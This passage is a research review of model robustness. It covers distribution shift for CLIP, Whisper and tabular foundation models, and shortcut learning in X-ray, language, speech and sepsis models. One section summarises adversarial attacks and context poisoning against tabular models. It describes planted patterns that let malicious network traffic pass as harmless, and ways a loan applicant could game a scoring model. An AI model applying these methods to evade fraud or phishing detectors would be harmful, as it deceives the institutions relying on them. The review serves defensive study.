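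To test the effect of captions, one study recovered the original text that people had posted with 463,622 ImageNet pictures. It trained one network with CLIP's objective, which matches pictures to captions, and another of the same kind on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy under distribution shift. Three other contrastive objectives, which learn from pictures alone, also gave little or no effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts) when trained on ImageNet pictures.

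Fang and colleagues then switched to YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on it reached 37.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 percent on shifted data. They also trained a model on the same photographs without captions, then taught it to classify using the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on shifted data, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

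They also tried over a hundred combinations of the prompts and class names that CLIP uses to classify pictures. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses also did. Since earlier work had found that the amount of data from one source doesn't change effective robustness, Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training pictures. Captions help indirectly, because they make it easy to collect varied pictures without hiring people to label them. The models in these experiments were much less robust than OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private, so applying the conclusion to it involves some extrapolation.

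*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) questions whether CLIP's gain is robustness at all. Suppose model A trains on ImageNet and scores 60 percent on ImageNet and 40 percent on YFCC. Model B trains on YFCC and scores 40 percent on ImageNet and 60 percent on YFCC. Both score 48 percent on a third set of pictures. If ImageNet is the reference, B looks more robust, because it matches A on the third set despite a lower ImageNet score. Using YFCC as the reference reverses the ranking.

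Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They then predicted accuracy on shifted data from both reference scores at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. The table gives average effective robustness, in points, across four shifted datasets. LAION is another collection of captioned pictures from the web.

| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
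| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |

The ImageNet models start below zero because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all the models together, including some trained on a mixture. The LAION models' apparent 11-point advantage disappears when a second reference is added. On artistic versions of ImageNet objects, R² rises from 0.216 with one reference to 0.982 with two.

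Averages near zero result partly from fitting the plane to the same models, so models left out of the fit provide a better test. For downloaded LAION models, which were not used in the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, though 7.49 points remained on the artistic pictures.

Neither group credits CLIP's training objective, but they disagree about what the varied data achieved. A model that has seen many drawings will recognise drawings better, which is useful but doesn't show that it can handle pictures unlike any in its training data. Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't settle the question directly for the original CLIP.

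### Whisper and the choice of reference

Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, is a close parallel to CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* and trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings before developers fine-tune it on transcripts. Their version was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech.

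Both models had a word error rate of 2.7 percent on clear LibriSpeech recordings. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. On 13 other test sets, Whisper made 55.2 percent fewer errors on average. The reduction ranged from 16.1 percent on harder LibriSpeech recordings to 74.7 percent on the Artie set.

The two models differ in data, objective and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is the cause. Size is unlikely to be the main cause. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters and a 6.7 percent error rate on LibriSpeech, yet it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets.

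The use of LibriSpeech as the reference set is also a problem, because it resembles the data on which wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned but not most of Whisper's training data. Shi and colleagues showed that a mismatch between the reference set and the training data makes a model look more robust, though they tested only images and left other modalities to future work. Adding a second reference set drawn from Whisper's web audio might remove much of Whisper's advantage.

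Several experiments suggest that data explain more of Whisper's advantage than method does:

- *Same design, less varied data.* *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation* (2025) trained one of Whisper's architectures on 960 hours of LibriSpeech alone. The result was far behind OpenAI's version on accented and children's speech. Altering the sound during training cut errors by up to 19.24 percent but left a large gap.
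- *Different method, suitable data.* In *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024), a standard wav2vec 2.0 model did much worse than Whisper on classroom recordings. After further training on unlabelled classroom audio, it came close to Whisper or beat it in most of the tests. For one recording from a distant microphone, a type absent from the labelled data, the extra audio cut the error rate in half.

*OLMoASR* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier attempts to reproduce Whisper with academic datasets that the composition of the data is central to robustness. It keeps Whisper's architecture and varies only the training data, which is the right design for separating the effects of architecture and data.

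The amount of data matters too, but with diminishing returns. Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model on different fractions of their data. Its average error rate on English was 30.5 percent with 3,405 hours, 10.9 percent with 54,486 hours and 9.9 percent with the full 681,070 hours. With the least data, Whisper's method did about as well as wav2vec 2.0, which averaged 29.3 percent on a slightly different group of tests.

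*Speech Robust Bench* (2024), which compares many speech models on disturbed recordings, found that larger models were more robust but that the amount of training data had little influence. Zimmerli and colleagues found the same pattern in images. These results are compatible with the evidence that data composition matters, because more hours of similar speech may not add new accents, rooms or microphones.

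On the same benchmark, models trained with connectionist temporal classification, an objective that scores possible alignments between the sound and the transcript, resisted adversarial attacks better than sequence-to-sequence models like Whisper, which write the transcript one token at a time. They did worse under other disturbances, such as noise. The method seems to matter here, but no method is best for both types of failure.

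### Covariate shift in images, concept shift in tables

Data type might still matter because different types tend to produce different kinds of shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that covariate shift is the usual problem in images because people label the same picture the same way everywhere, whereas concept shift is more usual in tables because they leave out variables that affect the answer.

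Let x be the recorded columns, y the answer and z a variable that nobody recorded. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) p(z|x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose a table records education but not industry, and the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. Among graduates, 80 percent of those in technology and 30 percent of those in other industries have high incomes. In one state, 60 percent of graduates work in technology, so 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent have high incomes. In another state only 20 percent work in technology, and the figure is 40 percent. The best prediction for a graduate changes from "high" to "not high", although the effect of industry and education on income is the same in both states.

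If the table had a column for industry, this would be covariate shift, and a model trained in the first state could predict correctly in the second. Whether a shift counts as concept shift therefore depends on which columns the table includes. Tables may be more prone to concept shift, but it comes from missing information, which can affect any data type. An X-ray, for example, may not show everything that determines a patient's later diagnosis.

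The main evidence comes from a 2023 conference paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, and its expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* covers 8 tabular datasets, 172 pairs of training and shifted data, and 90,000 model configurations. It found that concept shift was the most common type of shift and that training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Choices such as using boosted trees mattered more than the details of the robust objective.

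To separate concept shift from covariate shift, the researchers used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares a model's errors on similar inputs that occur in both populations. If the model does worse on those inputs in the new population, the difference counts as concept shift, and the rest of the drop counts as covariate shift. Among 169 pairs with drops of more than 8 points, the researchers attributed the drop mainly to concept shift in at least 80 percent. Because these pairs were selected for large drops, concept shift could be less common among shifts in general. The researchers also found that the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy becomes unreliable under concept shift.

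Gardner and colleagues report an exploratory result that seems to point the other way. In TableShift, changes in a model's predictions correlated with covariate shift at 0.99, and they suggest that covariate shift may drive much of the accuracy gap that label change leaves unexplained. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so their overall distribution can't change unless the inputs do. The correlation would be high even if concept shift caused most of the errors. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the accuracy gap itself and either type of shift.

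Labelled examples from the new population should help with concept shift, because you can't tell from unlabelled rows that the answers have changed. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 7,650 pairs of US states and territories, using three prediction tasks from census surveys. They wrote each row out as text, used a language model to convert the text to a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. Further training on 32 labelled rows from the new state improved results on the health insurance task by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts.

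The encoding helped less consistently without those labels. Among pairs where one method clearly won, the text-based method was best in 85 percent on the income task but only 45 percent on health insurance. A language model may contain information about how states differ, which could partly make up for missing columns. However, this experiment changes the encoding and the pretraining data together, so it can't separate their effects.

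The other half of the claim, that covariate shift dominates in images and language, rests on reasoning about labels. Nobody seems to have applied the same decomposition to photographs, text and speech, so the comparison between modalities remains untested. Speech does have at least one simple kind of concept shift, because the correct transcript for the same audio can differ between datasets. Radford and colleagues found that datasets write the same words differently, for example by putting a space inside contractions. Standardising the transcripts cut Whisper's measured error rate by up to half on some datasets.

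Tables can also undergo feature shift, in which columns appear or disappear between training and use. *TabFSBench* (2025) studies this problem. For example, a hospital might stop running a blood test that its model relies on. Standard photographs have no close equivalent, because a camera rarely stops recording one particular part of every picture.

### Tabular foundation models under shift

Unlike boosted trees and the networks in TableShift, tabular foundation models are pretrained on millions of tables and then predict on a new table from labelled example rows in their input, without retraining. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain in *When to Trust a PFN* why this pretraining doesn't prepare the models for distribution shift. In each pretraining task, the example rows and the rows to predict come from the same random process, so the model learns to predict as if new rows follow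 the same pattern as the examples.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN, a leading model of this type, that was pretrained on artificial data whose causal relationships change over time. It did not close the gap on their 14 datasets, and it made results worse on three image datasets, which a tabular model has to receive as rows of numbers. They propose an alarm that warns when a shift is likely to be harmful. The alarm uses unlabelled rows, so it can't detect a pure concept shift.

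*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: predicting home equity loan repayment, voting, and high lead levels in children's blood. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap in ROC-AUC between ordinary and shifted data ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. As in earlier benchmarks, models that scored better on ordinary data tended to score better on shifted data. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model did worse under shift, although they report a few small gaps in the opposite direction.

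The gaps look small next to those that Gardner and colleagues reported, especially on the loan task, where the best boosted-tree model lost 22.58 points of accuracy. But the proportion of people who repay changes greatly in that task. As in the example of the lender, such a change can lower accuracy without, on its own, affecting ROC-AUC. Loza and colleagues give no results for boosted trees on their measure, so we can't tell from their study whether foundation models are more robust.

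Loza and colleagues also compared models by pretraining data and found average gaps of 0.019 for real data, 0.015 for mixed data and 0.012 for synthetic data. These groups are unreliable. The real-data group includes Google's TabFM, which they describe elsewhere as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. The other models in that group are versions of TabPFN, which Nguyen and colleagues also describe as trained on synthetic datasets. The mixed group contains only one model. TabFM and LimiX have no results for the voting task, where the gaps were smallest, and this probably raises their groups' averages. The comparison therefore can't show whether pretraining on real tables makes these models more or less robust.

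## Attacks on tabular models

Loan applicants, fraudsters and operators of phishing sites all have reasons to fool models that use tabular data. Tables are the hardest data to fit into a common account of adversarial examples, because the usual definition assumes that a small change to the input doesn't change the correct answer. This holds for a photograph of a cat, which still shows a cat after every pixel changes by two brightness steps. In a table, a change of two could be negligible in a column for income in dollars but large in a column for number of children.

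*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes several other differences. An attacker can't change some columns, such as date of birth. Others accept only certain values, and some depend on each other, such as total debt, which is the sum of mortgage debt and card debt. A valid change can also alter the correct answer. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one column, but a lender would then be right to reject the application.

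Many of the best tabular models are collections of decision trees, which give an attacker no gradient to follow. If a tree checks whether income is above $30,000, raising income from $25,000 to $30,000 doesn't change the output, but one more dollar changes it abruptly.

### A loan application with five columns

In a made-up example, a loan applicant is 34, earns $32,000 a year, and owes $10,000, of which $6,000 is on credit cards and $4,000 is on other loans. The lender's model adds half a point per year of age and one point per $1,000 of income. It subtracts two points per $1,000 of card debt and one per $1,000 of total debt. The applicant scores 17 + 32 − 12 − 10 = 27, and the model approves applicants who score at least 30. Each change below adds three points.

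| Change | Possible? | Consistent? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age rises from 34 to 40 | No | Yes | – |
| Total debt falls to $7,000, other columns stay the same | Yes | No | – |
| Income rises to $35,000 | Yes | Yes | $3,000 more in earnings |
| Applicant pays off $1,000 of card debt | Yes | Yes | $1,000 in cash |
| Applicant moves $1,500 of card debt to a bank loan | Yes | Yes | A 3 percent fee, $45 |

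An applicant with $200 to spare can afford only the last change. It is also the clearest adversarial example, because the applicant still owes as much as before and is probably no more likely to repay. An applicant who earns more or owes less is a better risk, so approving them might be correct.

Counting altered columns would wrongly rank the false total as the subtler attack, because it changes one column and the debt transfer changes two. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) rejects such counts because columns differ too much, and limits the attacker's costs instead. *CaFA* (2025) also uses cost to measure the attacker's effort rather than how hard the attack is to notice.

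Researchers can enforce the other rules by repairing each altered row. The procedure in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) keeps each value in its valid range and of the right type, leaves unchangeable columns alone, and uses regression models to correct columns that depend on others. In the loan example, it would move the false total back towards $10,000, and the attack would probably fail.

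### How success trades against visibility

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, tested five attacks from image research on 11 datasets. Three datasets, including census records, mix numbers and categories, and the other eight contain only numbers. The four models were logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers designed for tables. There were no decision trees, and the attacks had full access to each model. The benchmark measures how noticeable an attack is in four ways:

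- **Proximity** is the straight-line distance between the original and altered rows.
- **Sparsity** is the number of columns that changed.
- **Deviation** shows whether the altered row counts as an outlier, given how the columns normally vary together.
- **Sensitivity** compares each change with the column's usual spread, so a change to a column that rarely varies counts for more.

Three of the attacks limit the largest change to any one column. They fooled the models most reliably, but on the census data nearly all the altered rows were outliers. The other two search for the smallest overall change that fools the model. DeepFool, which moves a row toward the nearest decision boundary, produced outliers 20 to 46 percent of the time on the same data. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced fewer, 14 to 34 percent, but often failed to fool the model. He et al. conclude that DeepFool best balances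 fooling the model with avoiding outliers.

That ranking depends partly on how they combine the four measures. They use a harmonic mean, which they say makes a weakness on any one measure count. But lower values mean a less visible attack, and a harmonic mean is pulled towards its smallest value, so the attack's best result dominates the score. If an attack scores 0.01 on one measure and 0.5 on the other three, its ordinary average is 0.38 but its harmonic mean is 0.04. The success rates also need careful reading, because they count every wrong answer, including those the model would give without an attack. Logistic regression was 63.7 percent accurate on a particle physics dataset, so attacks on it start with a success rate of 36.3 percent.

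A row can also do well on these measures and still be impossible. To feed categories to the models, He and colleagues split each categorical column into several yes-or-no columns, so 8 census columns became 99. Most attacks on the neural networks left these columns almost untouched, but projected gradient descent changed about half of them. With a limit of 0.3, it could make someone 70 percent married and 30 percent divorced. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), DeepFool instead altered columns such as race and sex, so the attack with the best balance can propose changes that no applicant could make.

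It is also unclear whether such measures predict what a person would notice. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that bank staff may check suspicious cases by hand, and that nobody had yet compared the proposed measures with human judgement.

### Attacks on tabular foundation models

According to *CaFA*, some earlier researchers had little success with attacks that obeyed a table's rules, and concluded that the rules make models more robust. Stronger attacks cast doubt on that conclusion. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used the two-stage method from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The first stage follows the model's gradients while repairing broken rules. The second is a genetic search, which needs only the model's outputs and so also works on tree-based models.

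The attacks targeted two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, along with tree-based models and ordinary neural networks. XGBoost is a widely used version of gradient-boosted trees, and a random forest averages many separate trees. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack, for the positive class only.

| Model | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
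| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFN | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. That is true compared with STG, but not with XGBoost, which did worse than both foundation models on phishing links and about the same on credit. XGBoost also faced only the search stage of the attack. The most and least robust models on each dataset were both ordinary neural networks, so neither the data type nor pretraining on many tables predicts the damage well.

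The researchers also tested whether attacks transfer, by trying rows altered to fool one model on the others. Lower figures mean better transfer.

| Attack made for → tested on | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest → XGBoost | 42.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| TabPFN → XGBoost | 32.7 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| XGBoost → TabICL | 29.7 | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| TabPFN → TabICL | 22.7 | 67.2 | 61.0 |

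Attacks made for TabPFN fooled XGBoost more often than attacks made for a random forest did. This is despite XGBoost and random forests both being built from trees, while TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. On two of the three datasets, attacks made for XGBoost also fooled TabICL slightly more often than attacks made for TabPFN did. So transfer doesn't follow the training method in these results. But the attack on the random forest was weaker to begin with, which may explain some of its poor transfer.

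A foundation model's vulnerability also depends on the labelled rows it receives as examples, known as its context. Attackers who knew TabPFN's exact context cut its accuracy on the credit dataset to 9.2 percent. When they had to use other rows from the same dataset, accuracy fell only to 32.6 percent.

This suggests a defence that changes the context but not the model's weights. Djilani and colleagues repeatedly attacked part of the context, then put the altered rows back with their correct labels. On credit, TabPFN's accuracy under attack rose from 9.0 to 41.2 percent. Ordinary adversarial training, which changes the weights, raised it only to 12.0 percent. Changing the context worked better for both models on all three datasets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The comparison may be unfair to adversarial training, because the researchers used a very low learning rate and may hardly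 have changed the weights.

The best adversarially trained ordinary models were still more robust, reaching 69.9 percent on the credit data. But adversarial training cut STG's accuracy on unaltered credit data from 66.0 to 16.7 percent.

### Tampering with the examples

Attackers can get a row misclassified by altering other rows in the model's context. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on network traffic records. They planted an artificial pattern in 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. Malicious traffic with the same pattern then passed as harmless 95.9 percent of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7 percent with TabICL, while accuracy on ordinary traffic barely changed. The pattern was extreme, though, with values ten standard deviations from the mean.

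Attackers who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when they chose a fifth of the rows. The data and the models were the same, so the difference in results came from what the attackers were allowed to do.

Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean rows for the test with the planted pattern, so that test doesn't compare training methods fairly. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* by giving TabPFN altered context rows and training XGBoost from scratch on the same rows. The table shows average accuracy in percent on 49 datasets under nine conditions.

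| Condition | What it does | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Leaves the data unchanged | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Noise padding | Adds noisy rows | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Hub poisoning | Flips the labels of rows that lie close to many others | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| Centroid injection | Adds wrongly labelled rows at the centre of a class | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Boundary poisoning | Flips labels near the border between classes | 84.3 | 81.9 |
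| Cube-root warp | Takes the cube root of each value | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Soft-exponential warp | Stretches each column with a smooth curve | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| Rank warp | Replaces each value with its rank in the column | 75.6 | 73.7 |
| Burial | Shrinks the strongest patterns of variation and magnifies the rest | 79.6 | 75.8 |

TabPFN was more accurate than XGBoost under every condition, but it also started 2.6 points ahead. Both models lost similar amounts of accuracy. Ranking lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 9.8 points and XGBoost's by 9.1, and the correlation between their losses across the eight alterations is about 0.95.

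### Does the data explain the similar losses?

Results for other models on 24 of the same datasets weaken the argument that the data causes the losses. That argument is that TabPFN and XGBoost learn in very different ways, so their similar losses suggest a cause in the data. The table gives the loss in percentage points. Mitra is another foundation model pretrained on artificial tables, and the neural network was trained from scratch on each dataset.

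| Model | Rank warp | Cube-root warp | Hub poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 8.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| TabICL | 10.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Mitra | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| XGBoost | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Neural network | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

The data alone doesn't explain the damage from ranking, because Mitra handled ranked tables with almost no loss in performance. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to Mitra's first step, which converts values to quantiles, their relative positions in the column, though Mitra also differs from TabPFN in other ways. How a model prepares its inputs may therefore matter more here than the data type or whether the model was pretrained.

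XGBoost's drop under ranking is odd, because a tree uses only whether a value is above or below a threshold. Ranking and the cube root both preserve order, so neither should affect XGBoost if training and test rows change in the same way, and the cube root did not. One possible explanation is that the same value received different ranks in the training and test rows, since a rank depends on the other rows present. Ranking also gave different numbers to equal values, which can turn a yes-or-no column into hundreds of distinct values. On 16 datasets with category columns, ranking lowered TabPFN's score by 17.2 points. If this explanation is right, TabPFN and XGBoost lost similar amounts because ranking made values inconsistent between training and test rows for both.

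Biloš and colleagues attribute the losses from ranking and hub poisoning to the foundation models' prediction mechanisms. TabPFN behaves as if it takes a vote among similar context rows, and TabICL behaves as if it picks the class with the nearest average. Both methods depend on distances between rows, which ranking distorts, and both models lost more than the neural network. But XGBoost doesn't compare distances between rows, and it lost about as much as TabPFN from ranking and more than TabPFN from hub poisoning. The comparison with the neural network therefore can't establish that these mechanisms caused the losses.

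### Which lessons from images carry over

Weak attacks can also make tabular models look more robust than they are. In TabAttackBench, one step-by-step attack became less successful against a transformer when it was allowed larger changes, with its success rate falling from 100 to about 40 percent on one dataset. Using more, smaller steps restored the attack's success. Djilani and colleagues built a version of their context defence using only the gradient stage of their attack. With this defence, TabPFN kept 94.7 percent accuracy on phishing links against that stage but only 25.9 percent against the full attack, about the same as with no defence.

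Nassiri and colleagues found that optimised changes to test rows usually fooled models, including XGBoost, more often than random noise of the same size, as happens with images. To get around the missing gradient, they trained a neural network to imitate each target's outputs and attacked the imitation, much as other researchers did with Chameleon's image tokens. However, their attack could alter every column freely, so some altered records might not correspond to any real network traffic.

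The way image researchers limit attacks works poorly on tabular data. For attacks that cap the change to each column, He et al. most often needed a limit of 0.3 on columns scaled from 0 to 1. That is nearly ten times the common image limit of 8/255, which fits the linear argument that attackers can do less within a given limit when there are fewer inputs. For an income column that runs from $0 to $200,000, a change of 0.3 is $60,000, which could easily change whether the lender should approve the loan.

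## Case reports of shortcuts in images, text, speech and tables

Models also fail without an attacker when they have learned a shortcut. Researchers have documented shortcuts in images, text, speech and tables, usually by finding a suspicious cue and then removing or changing it. Many of the best-documented cases are from 2018 to 2021 and involve outdated models, but the researchers had access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have for current systems.

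### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. A network trained on both sources had a ranking score (ROC-AUC) of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

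Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at an X-ray, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined New York and NIH test. Within each hospital, where this ranking can't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. The drop in Indiana therefore mostly reflects an inflated score on the combined test. Networks trained on just one of the two sources did no better in Indiana, though all the Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

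Zech and colleagues got firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. They built training sets with the same number of patients and the same overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how they split the cases between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

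The data type, architecture and training method were the same in every row. The networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from because of what the training data contained. They could identify the hospital without the metal token that Geirhos and colleagues mention. A network could identify the source of an NIH X-ray with at least 95 percent certainty from any one of, on average, 36 of its 49 regions.

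In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found an even worse version of this problem in COVID-19 detectors. Developers had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

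DeGrave and colleagues tested one suspected cue, the small markers that label left and right on an X-ray, by swapping them between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both places, so a detector that relied on sex might still score well at the new hospital without detecting the disease.

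### Sentences and silences

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or must be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. It was right 67.0 percent of the time on the SNLI benchmark, where always choosing the most common answer scores 34.3 percent. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" in ones that must be false and adding a purpose to ones that might be true. Their instructions included an example with some of these patterns.

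This proves that the benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that better models use it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three stronger models, which were given both sentences, on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell sharply, from 86.5 to 72.7 percent, but stayed far above chance, so the model can't have been relying on the second sentence alone.

A model that scores almost as well on partial input as on full input isn't necessarily using a shortcut. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a deliberately harder benchmark, a model scored 43.3 percent with both sentences and 42.6 percent with one. The paper concluded that the test was too difficult, because a model trained the same way scored about 86 percent on an easier benchmark.

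McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a cue that requires both sentences. A model can label the second sentence as following whenever all its words appear in the first. Under this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply that the doctor paid the actor. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. Four models scored below 10 percent on most tests where the rule gives the wrong answer, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

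McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built like the test, equal to about 8 percent of the original training set, and most of the models did very well, so the data was a large part of the cause. Architecture also mattered, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure had done better on some of the tests with the original data. Adding examples could also create a new shortcut. When the researchers left out some types of sentence, one model apparently learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

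*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the length of silences can help detect fake speech in a standard dataset. Genuine recordings had longer silences at the start and end than most synthetic ones, because developers of speech software usually trim silence. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

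A stronger detector's error rate rose from 7.35 to 35.32 percent when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from the test recordings. Part of that increase may come from the mismatch between untrimmed training data and trimmed test data. But the same kind of detector still had an error rate of 27.28 percent when trained on trimmed recordings, so the mismatch can't explain most of the increase. Trimming also removes legitimate evidence, because real silence contains faint background noise that software may fail to imitate.

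### Leaked answers and sepsis alerts

Researchers who work with tables more often use the term "leakage". Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In one case, the inputs for predicting high blood pressure included the use of blood pressure drugs. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

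Leakage is broader than shortcut learning. If the same patient appears in both the training and test data, the overlap inflates the score even without a misleading cue. Leakage also occurs outside tables, and Kapoor and Narayanan count Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detectors as an example.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a less certain case. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises a 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63, detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and was right in 12 percent of its alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

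One suspected reason for the sepsis model's poor results is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate in development by detecting that suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among several possible contributors, but they did not remove the predictor and measure the effect.

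Epic's second version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic had also switched from logistic regression to boosted trees and let each site tune the model on its own records, so we can't tell from the improvement what was wrong with the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version more directly by counting only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version evidently doesn't depend much on doctors having acted first.

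### A planted cue in tables

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting the cue themselves. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) did this with TabPFN, the foundation model for tabular data, in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*. They added a column that averaged 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, but in the test data the average for positive cases was −1. The table gives accuracy after this reversal.

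| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Bank customers | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Census income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Law students | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The abstract describes TabPFN as robust to spurious correlations and doesn't mention its collapse on the law data. Liu and colleagues discuss the collapse later in the paper and attribute it to severe imbalances in that dataset.

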